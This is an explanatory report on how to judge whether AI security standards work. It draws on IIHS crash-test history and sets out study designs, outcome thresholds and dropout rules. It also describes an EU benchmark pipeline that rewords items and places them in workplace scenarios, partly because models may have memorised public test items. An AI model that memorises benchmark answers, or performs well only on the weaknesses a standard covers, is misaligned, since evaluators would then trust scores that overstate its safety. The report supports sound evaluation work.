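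In the same study, IIHS repeated its older frontal test on the passenger side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. IIHS explains that carmakers design many models for a global market, and countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side. Nobody else ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had less reason to strengthen both sides. This suggests that several AI testing bodies using different attacks could lead developers to defend against a wider range of them.

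Testers can also make the choice unpredictable. Mays reports in Cars.com that IIHS picks the side at random for its roof-strength test. They can add the missing test too. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that after IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating, none of the midsize cars it tested had a poor or marginal structure on that side. This compares midsize cars with SUVs, so the new rating may not explain all of the difference.

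AI systems differ from cars because attackers can learn where a system is weak and aim there. If a car's death risk is 1% in a crash on its strong side and 3% on its weak side, and crashes hit each side equally often, the average risk is 2%. An attacker who could choose would always hit the weak side, so the risk would stay at 3% even if the strong side were made stronger. A standard that covers half of an AI system's weaknesses can therefore be worth much less than a crash test that covers half of a car. The link between scores and incidents may also change as attackers learn, so researchers would have to keep checking it.

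### Results that would favour each side

Before a study starts, both sides should agree on what would count as evidence, or either can explain away the result. The thresholds below are only one reasonable choice.

| Measurement | Result that favours supporters | Result that favours critics |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attacks of the kinds the standard covers | Success falls at least a fifth further among adopters than in the comparison group | Adopters' public scores improve, but fresh attacks succeed about as often as in the comparison group |
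| Attacks of kinds the standard omits | Success rate stays the same or falls | Success rate rises as developers neglect these weaknesses |
| Weaknesses estimated to remain unfound | Fewer among adopters | Fewer known weaknesses, but as many unfound |
| Incidents across adopters and non-adopters | The total falls | Incidents move to other products |

Some results would be inconclusive. If the best estimate were a 10% improvement, but the data were compatible with anything from 15% worse to 35% better, the study would have been too small to determine whether the standard helped. Critics couldn't cite it as proof that the standard was useless.

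A standard could pass the test in every row and still be a poor use of money. Critics who prefer bug bounties or open-ended red teaming would want a third group of companies that spends the same amount on those instead. If fresh attacks succeed less often against that group than against adopters, the critics would be right about where to spend the money.

The plan for a trial of a standard should state how researchers will treat companies that drop out, since those with bad results are the most likely to leave. Theodoro's study of agent logs shows that such a rule can change the result. The method met the criterion set in advance on 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs because of technical problems. Counting those 23 as failures made the evidence too weak to meet the criterion. Researchers should keep every company in its original group and continue to test its products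 if they can.

Researchers should also keep the test procedure the same throughout a trial. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that scores depend on how testers run the benchmark as well as on the model. If the grader or settings changed halfway through a trial, the resulting change in scores could be mistaken for an effect of the standard.

### Data sources already under way

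No public trial appears to have randomly assigned AI companies to a security standard, but some projects are collecting data that could be used in weaker study designs.

The most open of them follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to test them, but doesn't specify which tests provide useful evidence. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public system that selects 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks and groups them under the code's four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first release covers 18 models.

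The system runs each item in its original form, then rewords or reframes it in several ways and places it in an invented workplace scenario with documents and a conversation history. The original items don't count towards the final score, because models may have seen them in training.

The results provide a rough check for memorised answers. On a scale where 100 is safest, no model's average fell by more than about 3 points when the questions changed form, so crude memorisation of the public wording doesn't seem to explain most of the scores. The scenarios made a much bigger difference, with DeepSeek V4 Pro falling from 72 to 52 and Claude Sonnet 5 rising from 86 to 91. Scores on bare questions could therefore be very misleading about how some models behave in a realistic setting.

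Users can also switch from an average score to one that counts only a model's worst response to each item. Scores then fall by 14 to 37 points. Part of that fall is automatic, because the worst of several responses can't be better than their average. Worst-case scores are comparable only between models tested on the same number of variations.

Emmerson and colleagues have published their software and data, so anyone can repeat the tests when a developer releases a new model. Repeating them could produce a before-and-after record for each developer, and researchers can still download and test open-weight models that predate the code. Comparing developers that signed the code with those that didn't would provide weaker evidence, since careful developers may be more likely to sign.

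The system measures behaviour in tests, not incidents. Its variations are written in advance and don't adapt to the model. In a blind check of 96 variations, 83% preserved the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did, so some changes in score reflect a different question. Emmerson and colleagues say the dashboard is not meant to certify models or measure legal compliance.

FAR.AI's planned retests of new models are a second source of evidence. Researchers could attack each new version in the five fields the leaderboard covers and in others. If a developer's models improve only in the covered fields, the leaderboard may have influenced its work, although developers already had other reasons to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks.

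IIHS could test its ratings because American authorities record fatal crashes consistently, but AI has no equivalent record of successful attacks. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents sixth for cost-effectiveness among possible AI security projects. A shared record would need to include how many people use each product and which version was attacked, because a list of incidents alone can't show which products are more secure.
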